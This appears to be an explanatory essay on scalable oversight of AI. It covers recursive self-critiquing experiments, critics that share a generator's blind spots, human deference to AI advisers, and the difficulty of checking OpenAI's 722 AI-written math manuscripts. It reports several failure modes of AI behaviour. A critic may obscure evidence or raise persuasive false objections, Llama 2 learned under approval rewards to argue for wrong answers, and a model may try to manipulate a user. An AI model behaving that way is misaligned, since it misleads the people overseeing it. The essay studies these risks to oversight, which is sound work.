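A person who cannot check an answer or a critique of it might still be able to judge between two critiques of that critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 university graduates and two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. The questions came from Chinese mathematics and English exams and were too hard for most participants.

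At the first stage, participants saw two of the model's answers to an exam question. At the next, they also saw two critiques the model had written of those answers. Participants gave their own final answer at each stage. The model's critiques also ended in an answer, so the researchers could score both the participants' answers and the critiques' answers.

| Exam and model | People alone | Model's answers | People shown the answers | Model's critiques | People shown answers and critiques |
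|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8% | 46.1% | 53.1% | 47.7% | 56.3% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8% | 63.3% | 68.8% | 61.7% | 70.3% |
| English, 7B | 34.4% | 52.3% | 59.4% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| English, 72B | 34.4% | 65.6% | 67.2% | 65.6% | 64.1% |

People who saw the larger model's answers scored higher than those who saw the smaller model's, but they improved on the answers by less. Their lead over the answers fell from 7 points on both exams with the smaller model to 5.5 points in mathematics and 1.6 in English with the larger one. On the English exam, people who also read the larger model's critiques scored slightly below the critiques themselves.

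The percentages are consistent with a test of 64 questions, where each question is worth 1.6 points, so chance could explain any of these leads. The column for people alone measures how well they solved the questions themselves, not how well they judged the model's answers without help. The study therefore cannot show whether help slowed a decline in people's ability to judge.

A further layer of critiques lowered people's scores in three of the four rows and raised them in the fourth. Extra layers helped more when people had written everything. But Wen, Lou and colleagues also compared one person who read two critiques with a majority vote among people at the first critique stage, with a similar amount of total work. Averaged over five exams, the single reader scored about 1.6 points higher, or one question in 64. Much of the gain from extra layers may therefore come from pooling more people's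 work rather than from critiques being easier to judge than answers.

### Can critics keep up?

Assistance might keep pace with improving generators for two reasons. Developers can build a new critic from each new model, so critics should improve along with generators. And checking a flaw that someone has pointed out should be easier than finding it. Earlier experiments partly support both claims. Larger models missed fewer planted bugs, and law students worked faster when the assistant took them to the relevant page.

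#### Shared blind spots

A critic built from the same model as the generator may miss the errors the generator is most likely to make. Wen, Lou and colleagues measured this with two small models, which reviewed pairs of answers and then gave a final answer.

| Answers the critic reviewed | Gemma 2 9B, right | Qwen2.5 14B, right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64.3% | 98.4% |
| One right, one wrong | 42.3% | 55.5% |
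| Both wrong | 13.6% | 1.1% |

When both answers were wrong, Qwen almost never found the right one. This is partly because questions that a model gets wrong twice are harder than average. But a person who relied on such a critic would get the least help on the questions that the generator most consistently got wrong.

A critic built on another company's model may miss different errors, but it is only a partial solution. In the study of *Nature* papers, AI reviewers built on three companies' models repeated one another's points about three times as much as human reviewers did.

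A critic's recall can fall as the generator improves, even if the critic gets no worse, when the two models share misunderstandings. Suppose a generator makes 30 careless errors, of which the critic catches 90%, and 10 errors from a shared misunderstanding, of which it catches 10%. The critic catches 28 of the 40, or 70%. A better generator makes only 5 careless errors but still makes the other 10. The same critic now catches an average of 5.5 of the 15, or about 37%.

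#### Critiques that people cannot check

Help also fails if people can't tell a sound criticism from a false one. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the mistakes people made with a single adviser in the 2023 debate study arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An AI critic could do the same by pointing out a minor problem and omitting a serious one.

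Training a critic on people's ratings could also teach it to raise persuasive false objections, just as rewarding Llama 2 for approval taught it to argue persuasively for wrong answers. CriticGPT's training reduced this risk for planted bugs because the raters knew what the bug was, but raters can't be told about errors that no one has found.

*LLM Wardens* (2026) describes a trial of a different kind of help for people talking to a model that may be trying to manipulate them. A second model follows the conversation and can privately advise the person after each turn, but the person still has to decide which model to believe.

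#### People who only follow the critic

If people accept whatever the critic tells them, they will score the same as the critic, and a developer could get the same result more cheaply from an AI judge. Kenton and colleagues found this kind of deference in AI judges when a single adviser chose which answer to defend. The judges were about equally convinced whether the adviser was right or wrong. On text-only tasks without a hidden passage, the adviser chose correctly 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would score 84% and catch none of its errors. If the adviser were right 95% of the time, the same judge would score 95%, and assistance would seem to be keeping pace even though the judge would still catch no errors.

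In debates, judges did slightly worse when the model had chosen the right answer but much better when it had chosen the wrong one. Training on a judge's verdicts reinforces any wrong answers the judge accepts, so debate may be more useful for training than its average scores suggest.

A shared critique can also make people's opinions look more independent than they are. In a small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper using the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A trial on one conference paper cannot establish a pattern, but if critiques usually have this effect, agreement among assisted reviewers will be poor evidence that they are right.

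### Research-level proofs in 2026

Even if evaluators stay accurate, they fall behind when a generator produces work faster than they can read it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of leading AI developers using scalable oversight methods such as debate in production, and identifies no research on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output. In mathematics, the volume of AI output is already a practical problem.

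In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, corrected the claim almost at once. He explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found published work he had missed.

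On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and each selected result took the equivalent of about three hours of intensive computing in ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about the release, but the group has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

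Software has checked some of the work. About 42% of the main results have a formal version in Lean. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim, and that the result is new and worth knowing.

If each group has one main result, about 216 results have no formal proof. If an expert needed 40 hours to check each one, checking them all would take about 8,600 hours, or nearly five years of full-time work for one person. Based on OpenAI's average, producing all 372 took about 1,100 hours of computing, which can run in parallel. Adding experts to check the results is harder, because few people know any one research area well enough.

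Corrections began almost immediately. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, citing the website Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others. These 17 are 2.4% of the manuscripts, but that figure counts only problems already noticed, so it doesn't estimate how many manuscripts are wrong.

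Some of the papers are also hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague of the writer who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Kirchner and colleagues got similarly unreadable solutions when they rewarded only correct answers, though one reader's experience is little evidence of how OpenAI trained its model. A person did edit the paper on the Riemann zeta function for readability, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

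The Information Age writer also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model, about the results. The model called at least one of the prominent results "a serious hallucination" and advised against citing it without a full expert audit. That verdict needs checking too, because AI judges also reject sound proofs, as GPT-5.5 did in AdvancedMathBench.

OpenAI plans to publish more formal proofs, which would leave people fewer steps to check by hand. It also plans to fund workshops where specialists can examine the results.
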